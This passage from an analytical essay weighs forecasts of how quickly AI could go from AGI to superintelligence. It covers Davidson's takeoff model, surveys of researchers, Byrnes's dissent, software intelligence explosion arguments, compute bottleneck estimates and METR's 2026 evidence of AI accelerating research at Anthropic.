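Davidson then had to guess how much more effective compute the 100% AI needs than the 20% AI. One reason to expect a very small increase was that a person of low ability can probably do 20% of jobs, and the brains of the least and most able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten. But GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and that improvement looked smaller than the step from 20% to 100%, which suggested a larger increase. Davidson settled on a range from one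 to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four.

How quickly AI crosses that distance depends on feedback. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. In Davidson's model, the intelligence explosion begins when AI can do only part of the research, earlier than in Good's 1965 passage, where it follows the first machine to surpass people.

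A rough example shows how strong the second kind of feedback could be:

- If 20,000 good researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling costs 40,000 researcher-years. Because discoveries get harder, suppose that it costs 100 times as much by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years.
- If training the AGI takes 10^32 operations over four months, the hardware performs about 10^25 operations a second. At 10^16 operations a second for each AGI, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million of them.
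- Working in parallel without loss, 100 million AGIs would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. (The original example gives about a month.)

The obvious objection is that researchers also need things that thinking can't replace, such as chips and time for training runs. Davidson represented this with a standard formula from economics. In its simplest form, with two equally important inputs K and L, output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Davidson used a ρ of −0.5. If both inputs start at 1 and L then becomes infinite, output rises only to 4, because K is still 1. In his full model, unlimited cognitive labor would likewise raise the economy's output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more physical capital.

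Even with these bottlenecks, the model's central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years. Davidson's best guess was that the next stage, from AGI to AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take one to 12 months. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected AGI to increase the effort going into it more than tenfold.

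Although no step in this forecast is a jump, AI goes from a fifth of cognitive work to clear superiority in about four years. Davidson belonged to the same school as Christiano, but his estimate of the gap was shorter than the two years that Yudkowsky had offered as a fallback in 2008. By then the two schools disagreed less about the length of the gap than about what would come before it. (On Christiano's test of world output, Davidson's best guess fell between fast and slow.)

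The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them little better than guesses. The explosion disappears if extra researchers add almost nothing or bottlenecks dominate completely. Davidson's guess that AI investment would surge from about 2034 looked wrong within months. The model also assumes that no radically better method comes along. He thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees made such a method somewhat more likely, but not enough to change his forecast much.

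### What did AI researchers at large think?

Specialists in AI risk are a small group, and surveys of AI researchers give a very different impression. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the first survey in the table, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the last three. All the surveys asked about the time after "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), their stand-in for AGI.

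| Survey | People who replied | Answers on the gap | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all groups | 170 of 549 | 170 | 10% | 75% | 2040 |
| 2012–13, most-cited authors only | 29 of 100 | 29 | 5% | 50% | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | about 213 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | roughly 700 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2060 |
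| 2023 | 2,778 (15% of those invited) | about 281 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

Both the definition of HLMI and the question about what would follow it changed after the first survey. In 2012–13, HLMI meant AI that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the question was whether machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. From 2016, HLMI meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the question was whether AI would become "vastly better". The later definition is more demanding, which should make the remaining gap to superintelligence smaller.

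The drop from 75% to 50% between the first two surveys probably reflects a difference in who replied rather than a change of mind. About two-thirds of the replies in 2012–13 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. Attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median probability of 90% within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave 50%, the same as the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016.

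The figures from 2016 onward are more comparable, and the two-year figure stayed at a median of 10%. Researchers had plainly noticed that AI was improving. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had arrived, and the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But they did not conclude that superintelligence would follow HLMI more quickly. The typical respondent still gave a 40% chance that it would take more than 30 years after HLMI or never come. People tend to answer in round numbers, though, so the unchanged median could hide a small shift.

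Respondents took the idea of an intelligence explosion more seriously than the two-year figure suggests. In all three later surveys, they judged an argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. In 2023 the same researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people by 2047 when asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about all occupations. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes. It took three years, although experts guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Overestimating that time so badly doesn't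 prove that they also overestimate the gap, but it weakens their authority on the pace of AI.

### Byrnes's dissent

Byrnes thinks that people who turned toward gradualism wrongly assumed future AI would develop as language models have. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different kind of AI, which works more like the human brain, will reach it suddenly. He expects this to take between zero and 30 person-years of research after the new kind of AI first does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, gives a figure of millions of person-years for the same stage. In calendar time, Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most, and perhaps less than a week.

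Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which is compact enough for the genome to specify and didn't have to be adapted to each task. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found. He guesses that an AI built on it could learn to perform at a human level on something like a single gaming graphics chip.

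He also argues that the last stretch would be short. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but imitation stops helping at about the level of human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to human level is hard, but the same learning process can then take it further. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would be low, so the takeoff would be fast even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

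Byrnes addressed the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. The first proof came seventeen months later, ran to 17 million lines, and was found with the help of a language model. A short proof may yet exist, but the result counts against his forecast that language models would remain everyday aids, like search engines, though not against the existence of a better kind of AI.

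In the fullest reply to his post, a commenter applies Christiano's argument to the new kind of AI. Researchers would first build weak and inefficient versions, combine them with language models, and run them on the huge computing clusters that already exist. Someone would have used a far larger machine to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter adds that AI with a simple core could still take years to develop, as today's language models did, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. Game-playing programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and the commenter estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

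Another commenter added that evolution improves brains by small steps, so each component must have been useful when it appeared. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like AI might be useful in some sense, but language models might already do the same things better, so it would get little attention until it was nearly complete.

That answer is plausible for a system developed entirely on its own. It is less convincing if researchers can add the system's parts to language models and benefit from each one, which Byrnes doubts they can. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. His critic argued that, if the comparison holds, language models would first automate a large share of human work. The new AI would then overtake people over a year or two using vast amounts of hardware, which is very different from a small team building it in a basement.

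## Why did forecasts of a fast takeoff return in 2024 and 2025?

The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 relied on AI automating AI research, not on a missing insight of the kind Yudkowsky and Byrnes expected. Researchers at AI companies already make progress by proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. Once an AI can do this work as well as they can, a company can run huge numbers of copies on chips it already owns. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next AIs smarter and reduce the compute needed to run them, so the same chips do more research.

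In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays the same. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion had often argued that better chips take years to design and manufacture, but this version needs no new chips. It also involves a rich company's AIs training their successors, rather than one obscure AI rewriting itself as in the 2008 story. This process can start before AGI because AI research is only one kind of intellectual work.

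### The forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a company might soon run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He accepted that they would be short of computing power for experiments, but expected them to use it much better than people do.

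In 2025, the research group Forethought published several papers on the possibility of a software explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether one would happen, and in August Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large it would be. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April, described the same feedback loop at a fictional company.

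| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI that can do an AI researcher's job, plausibly by 2027 | Vastly superhuman AI, by the end of the decade | About a year | Several bottlenecks might slow it |
| Eth and Davidson | AI that can do all AI research | Dramatically more advanced AI | Months | It may not happen, though returns to research are probably high enough |
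| Davidson and Houlden | The same | At least three years' worth of AI progress at the earlier pace | Less than a year | About 60% likely, and about 20% for ten years' worth |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programmer, March 2027 | Superintelligence, about December 2027 | About nine months | Faster than most of its authors expected |

The last of these was never a median forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. The others had later medians and expected slower automation. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

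None of the four starts from AGI in the full sense. An AI might automate AI research while still doing badly at some other intellectual work. It would then become an AGI partway through the explosion, so the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be shorter than the times in the table.

Most of these forecasts would have counted as slow in 2008. By 2025 people routinely called them fast, and used "slow" for a takeoff in which AI also had to automate chipmaking and factories, even if that takeoff might transform the world within a few years. So these new forecasts of a fast takeoff were closer to what Christiano described in 2018 than to the original idea of a fast takeoff.

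MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), also at Forethought, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total effort should rise sharply. They expected mathematics to speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

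### Does the loop speed up or die away?

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but the easy discoveries come first. Forethought expresses the balance between these effects as r, the number of times the level of software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

To double software once more, researchers must multiply that total by 2^(1/r), but the previous doubling has given them twice as much AI labor. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, even with no new chips, and slows down if r is below 1. This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, but r is something researchers can try to measure.

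Suppose that the first doubling takes three months and that twice as many AIs always get twice as much done. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | About 256 years |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | About 10 months |

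Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, and got figures from about 0.8 for a chess program to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson compared the growth in AI efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

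Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the equivalent figure at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the figure to 2.1 if effort grew at the same rate as before. In the illustration above, that would shorten the time from 30 months to less than 10.

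Another problem with counting researchers is that they also got far more computing power for their experiments over the same years. If the extra experiments produced much of the progress, an estimate that credits it all to extra researchers will exaggerate what AI systems doing research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If replacing one with the other is easy, the companies should have bought much more computing power per researcher. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution. A software explosion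 is possible if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back however many AI researchers there are.

Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and researchers were good substitutes. For their second model, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AIs. These have become more expensive because the largest AIs have grown faster than the price of computing power has fallen. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

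So the same data support opposite conclusions. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. I don't think anyone should change their view much in either direction because of these numbers.

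Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This depends on small experiments being informative. If researchers must test ideas at nearly full size, an experiment will need as many chips as before, because a company will use the better algorithms to train a more powerful AI. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about the months it takes to train each new AI, saying that more efficient training can also be quicker.

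An elasticity below 1 limits the speedup, but the speedup can still be sizable. Davidson's 2023 model used the equivalent of 0.67 and produced a takeoff of about four years.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI might also automate most of research but not all of it. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed AI researchers, identified choosing research ideas as a task likely to remain unautomated. Even veterans can't reliably pick the ideas that will transform a field, and there are no correct answers to train an AI on, because nobody knows which hypotheses were promising until much later. The newsletter's interviewees at leading companies often thought AI would be recursively improving itself within a few years, while discussions in universities were rarer and more skeptical.

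A single kind of work that AI doesn't speed up can greatly limit overall progress. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, considered the extreme case in which coding is useless without a matching amount of other work. If researchers originally spent half their time on that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer contributed per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Either other work limits output less than in the extreme case, or much of the new code isn't worth much. Both are probably true to some extent, since people can now test ideas they would once have dropped because the code took too long to write.

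*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same problem by assuming that only humans can do some share of research tasks. Efficiency gains let a company run more AIs, but if every task is necessary, the human tasks still delay the rest. Capability gains also shrink the human share. On this model, ten million more copies of an AI with poor judgment may help less than a modest improvement in its judgment. The paper deliberately leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, so it addresses only one of the two bottlenecks.

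### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories and reorganized the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. In their view, faster invention does little to speed up the other two stages, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

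Someone who expects a software explosion can accept most of this objection, because an AI company can use its model for research before hospitals or law firms adopt it. The objection is strong against forecasts of explosive economic growth but weaker against forecasts of rapid progress inside one company.

It still bears on the gap, though, because superintelligence means exceeding people in virtually all domains. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If the broad ones depend on experience or data that AI companies don't have, the narrow ones could advance rapidly without them. The result would be an AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at running a business. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not changed their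 firm's productivity or employment in three years.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Almost all of this was theory until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a broad index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

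Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. AI research assistants speed up only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be running more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup, Cotra used a range of two to three times.
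- Better algorithms come from both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have increased four- to ninefold.
- Researchers are also using up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough figure was tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup, which is close. The square-root step assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity were near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, no amount of AI labor could have doubled the pace on its own. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the tightest kind of computing bottleneck, if AI caused most of the speedup.

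That is a big proviso, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI improves most easily. Some of the acceleration also began for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

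Progress can also accelerate without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues used an index like METR's to estimate whether AI had made it self-sustaining. They estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a return to research of about 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, which works out to about 15% per point. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% per point, though it was rising. So as of September 2026, the feedback loop was probably too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, but not by a large margin.

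### Changes in the date and changes in the gap

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts repeatedly. Most of the revisions have been about when takeoff starts, though people often report them as if they were all about takeoff itself.

At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again, partly by extrapolating how much AI was speeding up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, would arrive before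 2029.

METR's assessment then surprised them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speedup, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

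The forecasters who wrote the update all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Extending recent trends in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's figures, gives a median of February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters also form a small circle. Cotra works at METR, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article.

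METR measured how much AI speeds up research before AGI. A speedup at that stage makes AGI arrive sooner, but it shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence only if it continues after AGI, which depends on r and on the bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Its evidence supports forecasts only about that far ahead, and the gap may fall outside that period.

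The November update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027, meeting that date would require AI to go from there to general superiority in less than a year. A simple model of Davidson's, which assumes that a software explosion happens, puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026, with the superhuman researcher arriving somewhere in between. That leaves only months between the two, roughly as *AI 2027* depicted in April 2025.
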